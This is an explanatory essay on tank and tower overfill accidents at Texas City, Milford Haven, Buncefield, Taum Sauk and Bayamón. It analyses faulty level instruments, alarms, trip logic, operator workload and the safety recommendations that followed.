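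Starting from 13.3 feet at 9:51 and assuming a constant feed, the same arithmetic gives 67 feet at 11:16, which matches the CSB figure. Later estimates are too low, at 89 feet for 11:50 against the CSB's 98, and 122 feet for 12:42 against 140. Heat probably explains most of the gap. Raffinate expands by 22 per cent when its specific gravity falls from 0.67 to 0.55, and by early afternoon much of the tower was hot. This warming raised the real level while lowering the reading. The estimate also ignores changes in the feed rate, the space taken up by the tower's 70 internal trays, and any liquid that went into the surrounding equipment. Even with an error of 18 feet, it is good enough to show that the tower held over 100 feet of liquid when the reading was eight feet.

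It is less certain that a balance on the screen would have prevented the accident. The board operator knew that feed was coming in and that he had shut the valve, but he had no reason to distrust the level reading and thought the liquid was filling empty pipes. By 11:16 the tower had taken in about 50,000 gallons that morning, roughly a third of its capacity. He would have found a running total of that size much harder to explain that way than a flow rate on a page he was not looking at.

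He also had little time to work it out. He was running three process units alone, and BP had estimated that routine work on them took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when conditions were steady. It was his twenty-ninth 12-hour day in a row. The only supervisor on duty who knew the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and nobody with experience of it replaced him.

### From the top of the tower to the trailers

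At 12:41 the tower's pressure rose to 33 psi because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen left inside. The crew attributed this to overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier start-ups, so they opened a vent and turned down the furnace. The board operator, by now concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving the tower, began opening the level control valve in steps. Liquid began to flow out at 12:59.

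This was the right action, but for a few minutes it made matters worse. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The hotter feed heated the upper part of the tower, where the liquid expanded and began to boil. At 1:14 it spilled over the top into the vapour pipe, even though the total amount of liquid in the tower was already falling.

The pipe ran down the outside of the tower to three relief valves 148 feet below. A column of cool raffinate that tall adds about 43 psi to the roughly 21 psi already in the tower, for a total of about 64 psi at the valves, which were set to open at 40 to 42 psi. They stayed open for six minutes and released 51,900 gallons into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such discharges. The drum was a 1950s design, with a stack open to the air and no flare to burn off what came out.

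The drum's high-level alarm, whose float had a hole in it, did not sound in time to warn anyone. Technicians had tested the alarm every six months, but commonly by pushing the float up with a rod, which triggers the alarm even if the float has sunk. The board operator noticed that the alarm was silent and kept treating the problem as trapped gas. Minutes later, liquid rose out of the stack in a geyser about 20 feet high. The vapor cloud ignited at 1:20, most likely at an idling diesel pickup truck.

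### Milford Haven 1994

Investigators had asked for better displays after a similar accident eleven years earlier. On 24 July 1994 a lightning storm disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed about five hours later. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes the explosion to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems.

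The sequence began when a low-level alarm caused several valves to close. When the level recovered, one of them stayed shut while the control room showed it as open, according to *Explosion et incendies* by the Direction risques chimiques, the Belgian government's chemical-risks directorate. At Three Mile Island, the light had wrongly indicated that an open valve was closed. Liquid flowed into a distillation tower for hours but could not leave from the bottom, until a pipe on the flare system broke and released it.

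The Milford Haven operators also saw the plant only in separate parts. They had no material balance and did not know how to calculate one. The CSB notes that HSE recommended in 1997 that control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, summaries of the material balance. HSE also wanted an automatic device, such as a feed shut-off, to prevent overfilling. It addressed these lessons to the whole British refining industry, including BP, but BP's Texas City splitter had no material balance summary and no automatic feed shut-off.

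### Faults that people had already reported

During the maintenance shutdown, operators told their supervisors that the transmitter and the sight glass needed repair. On 10 March BP added new isolation valves to the work list so that technicians could get at the transmitter, and had them fitted. Supervisors then decided there was too little time left to repair the transmitter and postponed the work until after the start-up, and nobody cleaned the sight glass.

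On 22 March technicians began checking the critical alarms. A supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up, then initialled the procedure as complete. Operators had twice found that a valve for venting pressure did not move, but a supervisor signed that all control valves worked. The second high-level alarm had appeared in maintenance records several times in two years, and several of its work orders were marked closed. Maintenance workers told investigators that the repairs had never been finished, and the refinery's software allowed them to close orders for unfinished work. The CSB had already concluded in its preliminary findings that BP should not have started the splitter with known faults in the level indicator, the alarm and a control valve.

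A 1993 hazard analysis at the refinery counted the splitter's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling. A review of the relief system concluded, on the basis of the transmitter and its alarm, that an overfilled tower was not a credible event. Yet BP did not list them as critical instruments, and the CSB found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident. An overfill did happen in the same unit in February 1994, when another tower filled up over the course of a day while its level reading stayed at 91 per cent. Its relief valves released a large amount of vapour through the same blowdown system.

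### BP's account and the CSB's

In its final report, published in December 2005, BP stood by an earlier finding that its staff's failure to follow procedures was one of the critical factors in the explosion, according to *BP* (2005) in the trade magazine EHS Today. The company had already announced disciplinary action against supervisors and operators, and a spokesman quoted in EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* confirmed that it had fired several employees. The Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) also lists the placement of the trailers and the design of the blowdown stack among the critical factors, and adds that the final report identified underlying causes in the company's systems.

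BP was very probably right that following the procedure would have prevented the explosion. The false level reading would not have changed this. It never fell below 78 per cent before the overflow, so a controller with a set point of 50 per cent would have been opening the valve all morning.

The CSB also called the crew's errors immediate causes of the accident, but it disagreed about how much they explained. The slides for its public meeting, *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), say that people "do what makes sense to them at the time". This crew did what earlier crews had done in start-ups that ended without a disaster, and managers had the computer records that showed it. Every year, managers certified the start-up procedure as up to date, although it did not deal with the swings in level that operators had to manage. BP also had a program for recording when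 a unit went outside its safe limits, but it contained no upper limit for the level in this tower, and nobody had ever switched on its reporting function.

The investigators also traced the accident to BP's board and senior executives. They cited a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs in 1999, a target of another 25 per cent for 2005, a central training department reduced from 28 people to eight, and a habit of judging safety by the rate of personal injuries, which was low. Tracing a jammed switch to a budget decision in London is harder than tracing an overfull tower to a closed valve, but some of the links are well documented. BP merged two control-room jobs into one after the 1999 cuts, and a 2002 study of the refinery linked its equipment problems to a decade of falling maintenance spending. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a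 key risk.

Disciplining the crew would not have changed the reading the next crew saw. This seems the best reason to prefer the CSB account, even if one thinks it too readily attributes failures in the control room to decisions by corporate leaders.

### What the investigators asked for

The CSB recommended that BP equip the refinery's distillation towers with several level indicators and automatic controls to prevent overfilling, and set up its screens to show the material balance clearly. It asked the refinery to repair faulty equipment before any start-up, add a second board operator during start-ups, and train people on simulators or similar tools. It asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to write a fatigue standard limiting working hours and consecutive workdays. It also asked the federal workplace-safety regulator to require companies to review the safety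 effects of staff and budget cuts, as they already had to for equipment changes.

Better instruments alone might not have been enough. On 13 December 2005, nine months after the explosion, another distillation tower overfilled with its outlet valve closed, this time during a start-up at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Liquid got into the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. The tower's newly installed level transmitter had failed. Pressure gauges on the tower could have shown that the level was high, but they were not working either.

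## Buncefield 2005: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

Two days before the overfill at Whiting, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. The petrol formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 06:01 on Sunday 11 December 2005, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the industrial estate next door was nearly empty at that hour. Unlike the Texas City tower, the tank had an automatic cut-off with its own sensor, but the cut-off did not work because a padlock was missing.

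HSE and the Environment Agency investigated jointly as the Competent Authority for major hazard sites, while the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board supervised them and made recommendations. Criminal proceedings kept the Board from publishing much about why the equipment had failed. The fullest account came out in 2011, after the trials, in the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations.)

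### The night of 10–11 December

Tank 912 could hold 6,000 cubic metres. It belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture of Total and Chevron that had a board but no employees, so Total's staff ran the site. At 18:50 on the Saturday the tank began to receive unleaded petrol by pipeline from a refinery in Essex, at about 550 cubic metres an hour. Around midnight the staff closed the terminal to road tankers and checked the stock, and by 01:30 they had found nothing wrong. At 03:05 the level reading for Tank 912 stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing into the tank.

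Investigators give two times for the start of the overflow. In its initial report of July 2006, the Board calculated that the tank was full at about 05:20. The Competent Authority later put the overflow at 05:37, a minute before a camera recorded vapour near the tank. The later time fits better with the Authority's estimate that over 250,000 litres escaped. At the recorded flow rates, about 250,000 litres would have entered the tank between 05:37 and the explosion, compared with about 400,000 from 05:20. Either way, the tank was a little under four-fifths full when the reading froze, and the supervisors had more than two hours to notice.

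The petrol overflowed through vents in the tank roof, broke into droplets as it fell and evaporated, chilling the air until a white mist formed. With no wind, the cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers waiting to load saw it and warned the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion.

HSE had based its planning advice for the area on a large pool of burning fuel, which it thought more dangerous to the neighbours than any likely vapour cloud. In the open car parks beside the depot, the blast pressure reached an estimated 700 to 1,000 millibars. According to the Board, a method in current use would have predicted 20 to 50 millibars.

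### How the gauge worked and why its alarms stayed silent

The level reading came from a servo gauge, in which a small displacer hangs on a wire from a motor-driven drum and sits at the surface of the liquid. When the liquid rises, it carries more of the displacer's weight, so the pull on the wire drops. The motor then winds in wire until the pull returns to normal, and the length of wire still unwound gives the level. Unlike the fixed displacer at Texas City, this one can follow the surface up the whole height of a tank.

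The gauge's drawback is its many moving parts. If a gear binds or the wire winds badly onto the drum, the displacer stops moving and the reading stays at the last level, so a tank that is filling appears to be idle.

The gauging system had three high-level alarms for each tank, all using the reading from the same gauge. Control-room staff could choose the level for one. The "high" alarm was set below the tank's maximum working level, and the "high-high" alarm was set below the height of the separate cut-off switch. The reading froze below all three alarm levels, so none of the alarms could sound, however much petrol went in.

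The alarms' silence mattered more at Buncefield because the staff used the alarms to control filling. An operator who is used to acting when an alarm sounds has little reason to check a tank whose alarms are quiet. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield*, an account by a former HSE inspector, explains that the depot called its control-room operators supervisors. Each of the eight supervisors used the alarm levels differently. They sometimes let a tank fill past the "high" alarm and, when space was short, past the "high-high" alarm too. The written procedures gave no guidance on when this was acceptable.

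### A gauge that stuck about once a week

Tank 912 returned to service on 31 August 2005 after maintenance. Between then and the explosion, less than fifteen weeks later, its gauge stuck 14 times. HSE's guidance lets a company assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously, at best, once in about eleven years.

The supervisors could usually get the reading moving again by "stowing" the gauge, which meant raising the displacer to its highest position and letting it settle back onto the liquid. At other times they called out Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained the gauges. Its engineers found stiff gears and adjusted them, but never properly identified why the gauge kept sticking.

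Each fix worked for a while, so each sticking looked like a small problem already solved. Nobody entered the 14 stickings in the depot's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Motherwell did not ask why the depot kept calling it out. One supervisor did ask for a back-up high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on its high-level switches, but the switches were often out of action, which made it depend more on the gauge. In the spring of 2004 staff knew that the old switch on Tank 912 did not work, yet they kept the tank in use for about three months until a new switch arrived. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, had operated without a working switch for at least nine months.

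### The switch, its lever and the padlock

The petrol in Tank 912 lay under a floating deck, a lid that rises and falls with the liquid to hold down the vapour. The switch sat on the fixed roof above, with a weight hanging from it into the tank. It was supposed to work as follows:

1. As the tank overfills, the deck reaches the hanging weight and lifts it.
2. The weight no longer pulls down on the switch, so a magnet inside the switch rises.
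3. The magnet reaches a reed switch, a pair of thin metal contacts in a sealed tube that move when a magnet comes near.
4. The contacts change state, which sounds an alarm and closes valves on the incoming pipelines.

A lever on the outside let technicians check the last two steps without overfilling the tank. It had three positions:

| Position of the lever | Effect on the magnet | Result |
|---|---|---|
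| Horizontal (normal use) | Free to rise when the deck lifts the weight | The switch works |
| Raised (test) | Lifted to the reed switch by hand | Alarm and shutdown, as if the tank were full |
| Lowered | Held down, away from the reed switch | The deck can lift the weight, but nothing happens |

The lever's lowered position served no purpose on this tank. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch so that it could also detect a low level, and technicians test it in that role by pushing the lever down. On a tank that needs high-level protection, pushing the lever down disables the switch.

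The padlock held the lever horizontal. Without it, the lever could fall under its own weight and that of the hanging parts when a technician let go after raising it for a test. The alarm would have sounded correctly during the test, but the fallen lever would then disable the switch and leave the tank unprotected.

With the lever down, the magnet sat below the reed switch, where it also sits when the tank is not full. The disabled switch therefore sent the same signal as a working one, and nobody in the control room would have seen a difference. TAV made another version in which the magnet normally sits beside the reed switch, and moving it in either direction raises an alarm. A dropped lever would have set off that alarm immediately, but Motherwell had ordered the other version.

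The usual formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), λT/2, assumes that a device works immediately after a test. At Buncefield, a test could leave the switch disabled until somebody noticed that the lever was in the wrong position. More frequent testing would only have created more opportunities for the lever to fall.

### How the padlock's purpose got lost

The test handle on TAV's earlier switches rested in a notch, so the padlock was only an extra precaution. In 1996 TAV introduced a larger lever that was easier to reach and simpler to make but had no notch, so only the padlock kept it in place. TAV's documents still described the padlock as a security feature, and TAV's engineers did not study what would happen if a customer left it off.

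Motherwell ordered the new switch for Tank 912 in 2004. TAV knew that its switches went to high-hazard sites, but it did not ask what this one was for. Motherwell's staff were experienced, but they did not get the technical data from TAV, and they seem to have thought the padlock was there to stop tampering. They installed the switch without the padlock on 1 July 2004. Many of TAV's other customers had made the same assumption and left it off.

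A formal review might also have caught the mistake. HOSL's safety report required one whenever someone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the switch. The old and new switches had visibly different test mechanisms, and a reviewer who asked how to test the new one might well have asked what the padlock was for. Nobody on the site's staff knew that the lever needed a padlock after each test.

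In June 2006 inspectors ordered the manufacturer, TAV, to warn its customers and to supply new instructions and labels. HSE sent a safety alert to site operators in July, and the Board noted that many similar sites in Britain and abroad relied on this type of switch. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is a better remedy than a label because it works even if the installer doesn't know about the hazard.

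In July 2010 a court fined Total £2.6 million and HOSL £1.45 million. It fined TAV and Motherwell, the two companies most directly responsible for the state of the switch, £1,000 each. The judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency more than cost cutting, whereas the CSB had emphasised cost cutting in its account of BP.

### One screen, and a pipeline run from elsewhere

A supervisor who checked Tank 912 at half past three might have noticed that its level reading was not rising even though the tank was being filled. The control room made this difficult because the whole gauging system had one screen, which could show only one tank fully at a time, with the windows for other tanks stacked behind it. That night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack, behind four others.

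The supervisors at Buncefield had no flow figures to compare with the tank level. The board operator at Texas City had both, though nobody had trained him to compare them. Three pipelines fed the Buncefield depot, and the supervisors controlled only one, the Finaline from Humberside. Staff elsewhere ran the two UKOP lines, including the one filling Tank 912, and the supervisors had no access to the SCADA displays that showed whether those lines were running or how fast. They could work out the flow only from how fast the gauge showed a tank filling. When the gauge stuck, they lost both the level and their only measure of the flow. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into Tank 912 rose from 550 to about 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

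The Competent Authority also found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. A second large batch of unleaded was arriving through the Finaline. The shift handover form covered only that pipeline, and the supervisors had about 15 unpaid minutes to explain the rest. Anyone who thought the UKOP petrol was going into another tank would have considered a steady level in Tank 912 normal.

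The supervisors' workload added to the problem. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and with overtime a supervisor could work 84 hours in a week. Some supervisors kept a small alarm clock in the control room to remind them when a tank was nearly full.

A supervisor who spotted the danger had no direct way to stop the flow. The screen showed a red emergency stop button meant to close the valves at the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this. With the high-level switch disabled, a supervisor could only telephone another terminal or go to a manual call point on the neighbouring company's site.

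Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level readings did not match the filling data. The Competent Authority thinks such an alarm might have alerted the supervisors before the tank overflowed. It would have been cheap to add, and it is the only possible alarm that a stuck gauge would have triggered.

### The case for a cut-off that needs no operator

When the Board called for automatic, separate cut-offs in 2007, existing standards already favoured an independent high-level sensor. Except at unattended sites, though, they allowed a depot to connect the sensor to an alarm and rely on a person to stop the flow. A joint task group of companies and regulators, set up after the accident, had not asked for automatic systems either.

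The Board wanted a cut-off that would still work if the operator watching the gauge was distracted. It added that engineers can test, inspect and audit an automatic system with more confidence than a manual one. It called its recommendation a starting point and did not want it to replace a risk assessment of each site.

The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which companies, trade unions and regulators wrote together, shows how much an alarm asks of an operator. The operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and then do it, all before the tank overflows. One worked example is a tank 20 metres tall that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The Group allows two minutes for an automatic trip to stop the flow:

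1,200 × 2 ÷ 60 = 40 cubic metres, or 8 centimetres of level

So the trip is set 8 centimetres below the top. The example allows five minutes to respond to the alarm, which puts the alarm 20 centimetres below the trip. Five minutes is not long for someone who has never heard that alarm before, and would be very short for someone who had to telephone another terminal.

For these reasons, the Group credits an ordinary alarm with no better than one failure in ten, HSE's usual figure. Even that figure normally applies only if the whole chain from sensor to valve is independent. The three gauge alarms at Buncefield would not have met this condition, because their sensor was not independent.

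Companies had tended to expect too much of their operators. After the accident, depots had to calculate how much overfill protection they needed, and HSE and its laboratory checked some of the results. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008) lists the errors they found, including human error rates that were too optimistic, credit taken twice for human tasks that were not independent, and no allowance for common-cause failures of equipment.

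Tank 912, however, already had an automatic cut-off that used a separate sensor from the gauge and did not depend on the supervisors to act. A depot could therefore have met the main requirement of the Board's recommendation on paper and still had this accident. The recommendation makes most sense for the many depots that relied on a person to respond to an alarm, where the argument for it is strong.

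Some of the Board's less prominent recommendations matter more for Buncefield itself. The Board asked depots to review how they tested their cut-offs and how they managed changes of equipment. It also wanted the industry to move from simple switches to sensors that detect their own faults. It suggested putting the high-level sensor in a small side tank, connected to the main tank by a pipe at the maximum safe level. Technicians could then test the sensor with real liquid without overfilling a tank or needing a lever to imitate a full one.

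### What British depots adopted

In May 2008 the Competent Authority drafted a standard for tanks of petrol and similar liquids. It required an automatic cut-off, separate from the gauge, with a safety integrity level (SIL) of at least 1. SILs are numbered from 1 to 4, and each covers a range of probability of failure on demand (PFD). A SIL 1 system should fail between one in a hundred and one in ten of the times it is needed. The Authority expected existing depots to comply by the end of 2011. Sites where a sudden shutdown could cause a dangerous pressure surge in the pipeline instead had three years from the date when someone found a practical solution.

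The Process Safety Leadership Group adopted much the same benchmark in December 2009. The benchmark applied to above-ground petrol tanks with walls more than 5 metres high that filled faster than 100 cubic metres an hour. Tank 912 had been filling at more than five times that rate. Companies had six months to compare their sites with the guidance and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the regulator.

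The Group was less strict than the Board about relying on operators. In its guidance, it asked for a cut-off that is "preferably" automatic, but allowed an existing depot to keep a person in the system if the depot could show that an automatic cut-off would create more serious risks elsewhere and that its alternative reduced the risk just as well. The Group followed the Board more closely on control of the pipelines. It said the receiving depot should have final control over the filling of its tanks, through valves and systems on its own site, so that stopping a delivery does not depend on a telephone call.

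## Taum Sauk 2005 and Puerto Rico 2009: two more overfills

Three days after the Buncefield explosion, pumps overfilled a mountaintop reservoir at Taum Sauk, Missouri, and the overflow washed away part of its dam. The reservoir's level transmitters had come loose and were reading about four feet low. In October 2009, a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Bayamón, Puerto Rico. The tank's transmitter had stopped sending data, and staff were calculating the filling time by hand.

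### A reservoir without a spillway

The Taum Sauk plant usually pumps water up Proffit Mountain at night and lets it run back down through turbines by day. Its owner, the utility AmerenUE, ran it remotely, with operators at another dam starting and stopping the pumps on instructions from St. Louis.

No river fed the upper reservoir, and its designers had left out a spillway, the channel that lets surplus water run off. Preventing an overflow therefore depended on stopping the pumps in time. The dam was a bank of dumped rock with a ten-foot concrete wall on top, and the plant routinely stored water against the wall. Since 1963 the bank had settled unevenly, by one to two feet. The lowest section of wall, Panel 72, now stood at 1,597.0 feet above sea level, a foot lower than the section beside the instruments.

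The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such plants, had its own staff investigate and also appointed three outside engineers. According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), the plant had historically kept the water at least two feet below the lowest part of the wall, but from 2004 AmerenUE filled the reservoir to within one foot of it. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006), the outside engineers, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, thought one foot far too little for the new instruments, whose transmitters could be wrong by more than half a foot even when correctly mounted.

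### How the transmitters came loose

AmerenUE had installed those instruments in late 2004, when it lined the leaking reservoir with a plastic sheet. Three pressure transmitters sat in a plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope to a height of about 1,500 feet. The control program worked out the level as

water level = height of the transmitters + depth of water above them

The pressure gives only the depth. The program treated the height of the transmitters as fixed.

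The earlier instruments had been anchored to the concrete, but bolts would have pierced the new liner, so the installers tied the pipes to two steel cables secured only at the top and bottom of the slope. The fasteners failed and the pipes bowed sideways, probably because of the rush of water from the pumps. The transmitters' cables were fixed at the top of the wall, so a bow in the pipe drew the transmitters up the slope. FERC calculated that a 15-foot bow in a 100-foot stretch would raise them by 3.6 feet. They would then have less water above them, and the program would report a level 3.6 feet too low.

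### A fixed correction for a growing error

On 25 September 2005, waves driven by the remnants of Hurricane Rita washed over the wall and cut gullies up to a foot deep at its base. Two days later, when there were no waves, employees climbed onto a vehicle to see over a wet part of the wall. They found the water within four inches of the top, while the controls showed 1,596 feet. One transmitter's reading differed from the other two by a foot, so they excluded it from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result.

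In early October, staff found the bowed pipes. They lowered the reading at which the last pump would stop from 1,596 feet to 1,594, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to an internal email. The wall's lowest point was at 1,597 feet, so the new setting protected the dam only while the reading was less than three feet too low, and the pipes could still move. AmerenUE finished designing a stiffer mounting on 25 October, but installing it required a diver and low water, so the company postponed the work until spring. In the meantime, staff checked the water level by eye once a week. AmerenUE did not tell FERC about any of this before the dam failed.

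A pressure gauge in the powerhouse, at the bottom of the supply pipe, also measured the reservoir's level. It was less accurate than the reservoir transmitters and was useful only when the pumps and turbines were off. Its readings drifted from theirs in summer as the water warmed, but the two had agreed closely the previous winter. On the morning of 13 December, the powerhouse gauge read 4.2 feet higher than the transmitters, an error more than a foot larger than the new setting allowed for.

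The readings had also become physically implausible. On 11 December both pumps ran for 20 minutes while the reading rose by two inches, when the water should have risen nearly three feet. On the night of 13 December the reading fell by 1.5 feet in one minute during pumping. The system recorded and displayed these readings but had no alarm for a level that rose too slowly. FERC thought such an alarm might have prompted an operator to investigate.

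### Emergency probes above the top of the wall

The back-up used two probes rather than the transmitters. The probes hung near the top of the wall, and each completed an electrical circuit when water touched it. In November 2004 they were at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, where they could have stopped the pumps before an overflow. By the time of the accident they were more than a foot higher.

| Position | Height above sea level (feet) |
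|---|---|
| Top of the wall beside the probes | 1,598.0 |
| Upper probe | 1,597.7 |
| Lower probe | 1,597.4 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |

Hendron and colleagues counted 33 wall panels whose tops were lower than the upper probe. An employee came close to noticing the problem in an email of 7 October, writing that the probes were seven and four inches below the top of the wall and that the lower one should have responded on 27 September, when the water was four inches from the top. It probably didn't respond because the wall's height varied, and the employees had looked over a low section while the probes hung beside a high one.

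Nobody could tell Hendron and colleagues when or why the probes had moved. FERC's staff reported that the probes were moved to avoid false trips. A later report said employees had wanted to keep the plant running at full capacity, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. The two explanations are compatible, because every false trip interrupts pumping. An employee removed the probes soon after the collapse, but the October email had already recorded their positions.

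### One probe or both

At first, either probe could stop the pumps. In December 2004 AmerenUE changed the program so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds to stop them.

| Lower probe | Upper probe | Original logic: either probe | Changed logic: both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Pumps run | Pumps run |
| Wet | Dry | Pumps stop | Pumps run |
| Dry | Wet | Pumps stop | Pumps run |
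| Wet | Wet | Pumps stop | Pumps stop after 60 seconds |

(If one of the two computers reading the probes lost communication, the program accepted the other probe alone.)

Engineers call the original arrangement one-out-of-two voting and the changed one two-out-of-two. If each probe has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed, independently of the other, one-out-of-two voting fails with a probability of 0.0001. Under two-out-of-two voting, the failure of either probe disables the protection, so the probability is about 0.02, twice that of a single probe. In return, the plant has fewer false trips, because one faulty signal can no longer stop the pumps. If a third probe is added and any two of the three can stop the pumps, the protection fails with a probability of about 3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0003, and one false signal still cannot stop them.

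Two-out-of-two voting was a poor safeguard against waves, which AmerenUE's staff blamed for the false trips. The probes' tips were only about three inches apart in height, so a wave that reached the upper one would wet both. The time delay dealt with waves much better, and FERC suggested that ten seconds would have been enough. Because rising water reaches the lower probe first, requiring both also meant that the pumps would stop only when water reached the upper one, even if both probes were working.

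On 14 December one pump stopped automatically at 4:39 a.m. Hendron and colleagues estimate that water began to spill over the wall at about 5:07. At 5:15 the remote operator manually stopped the other pump at a reading of 1,593.7 feet, following an instruction to stop just short of the automatic setting. The true level was probably about 1,597.7 feet, which submerged the lower probe but left the upper one dry or barely wet. The upper probe, the only one that could trigger an alarm or leave a record, did neither.

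FERC found that the original logic, with a ten-second delay, would have stopped the pump and kept at least another 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. By the time it stopped, the water would already have been nearly five inches above Panel 72. FERC did not say whether the dam would have survived, but there is some reason to think it would have. The dam broke between Panels 88 and 99, where the top of the wall was surveyed at about 1,597.4 to 1,597.5 feet, almost level with the lower probe. If the pump had stopped with the water at that height, little would have gone over this stretch, and the bank at Panel 72 withstood a deeper flow.

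After the accident, AmerenUE found another fault. The program for the pump that had stopped at 4:39 used a misspelt name for the probes' signal, so the probes could not have stopped that pump at any height. The mistake dated from September 2005, long after technicians had tested the probes by dipping them in water. The plant had no formal procedure for testing changes to the program, and whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

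### The flood

The breach was about 656 feet wide at the top, and the reservoir emptied in 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons ran down the mountain, according to the trade magazine ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure*. The flood destroyed the home of a state-park superintendent, injuring three children in a family of five. It also caught motorists on a highway and badly damaged the park and its campground. It affected about 180 acres of timber (Rydlund, 2006, *Peak Discharge, Flood Profile, Flood Inundation, and Debris Movement*). The plant's lower reservoir caught most of the water, and the river stayed within its banks at the next town.

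The Missouri Public Service Commission blamed AmerenUE's management for the collapse, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure*. Hendron and colleagues listed the missing spillway, the loose transmitters and the high probes among the primary causes. A spillway large enough for the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure whatever the instruments showed.

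### Bayamón 2009: a filling time worked out by hand

On 21 October 2009 a tanker arrived with 11.5 million gallons of petrol for the Caribbean Petroleum Corporation's terminal at Bayamón. The only tank big enough for the whole cargo already held some fuel, so the staff divided the delivery among several tanks, according to the CSB's *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015).

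Each tank had a float on a steel tape, connected to a dial on the tank's side. Since 2004 transmitters had also sent the readings to a computer, which calculated the filling rate. But lightning often knocked the transmitters out, and replacements took weeks. The one on Tank 409, which could hold five million gallons, had been out of service since the previous week. An operator therefore read the dial every hour and radioed the level to the supervisor. The supervisor converted it to a volume with a printed table and calculated:

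time until full = remaining space ÷ rate of flow into the tank

At 10 p.m. on 22 October the operators sent the full flow into Tank 409, and the supervisor estimated that it would be full at 1 a.m. The 11 p.m. reading gave the same estimate. The tank began to overflow shortly before midnight.

The tank level and flow rate used in the calculation were both doubtful. The CSB found that float gauges of this type were prone to sticking and slipping, and that the company maintained them badly. The ship controlled the incoming flow, which varied, and the terminal had no meter to measure it. Operators also tended to leave the next tank's valve slightly open, because the pressure made a closed valve hard to move, so an unknown share of the petrol could flow into that tank instead. The CSB listed a faulty gauge, the varying flow and a possible failure of the tank's floating roof as likely contributors.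 It could not confirm the cause, partly because the explosion had destroyed the roof.

The two matching estimates suggest that the level reading was wrong. If the dial had been accurate and the petrol had been arriving faster than the supervisor assumed, the 11 p.m. reading would have been higher than expected, and the second estimate would have been earlier than 1 a.m.

Hourly rounds left little margin for such an error. At about 10,500 barrels an hour, the ship could deliver some 440,000 gallons, nearly a tenth of the tank's capacity, between readings. The operator returned at midnight and found a strong smell of petrol and a white fog. It was too dark for the crew to see where the petrol was coming from. The inspection log recorded the drain valve in the wall around the tank as closed, but it was open, and this type of valve looks the same open or closed. Petrol ran through it to a pond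 in the wastewater area, where the vapour ignited at 12:23.

Nearly 200,000 gallons had escaped. Seventeen of the site's 48 tanks burned, and the blast damaged about 300 homes and businesses up to 1.25 miles away. Nobody died, and three people at a nearby army base had minor injuries.

### Why the tank had no separate protection

Tank 409 had no independent high-level alarm and no automatic cut-off. The company had installed a computer system with a high-level alarm by 2001, after an earlier overflow, but the system's alarms were not working in 2009.

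American rules mostly allowed this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had exempted petrol from its accident-prevention programme in the 1990s, after a legal challenge by the American Petroleum Institute. The EPA believed that petrol "does not represent a significant threat to the public of vapor cloud explosions". Its oil-spill rules required only one method of preventing overfills. The National Fire Protection Association's code let a terminal choose between regular gauging by staff, a high-level alarm and an automatic cut-off. After an overfill explosion killed one person in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, the city's fire department had asked for several of these measures together, but the association's committee called that "inappropriate and unjustifiably burdensome".

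The rules only partly explain the accident. According to the CSB, the fire code in force in Puerto Rico called for an automatic shut-off on tanks like this one, though the CSB criticized the code for not requiring an independent alarm. The company also had ample warning from 15 spills between 1992 and 1999, eight of them overfills. The government estimated in 2006 that an automatic shut-off would cost $12,000 to $18,000 a tank. At that price, fitting all 48 tanks would have cost less than $900,000, while the damage at the army base alone came to more than $5 million.

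The CSB found 22 other overfills and vapour cloud explosions at fuel terminals, 16 of them in the United States. It asked the EPA to require a risk assessment at each terminal and an automatic cut-off separate from the tank's level controls. The CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025) repeats its finding that existing rules do not robustly protect the public.

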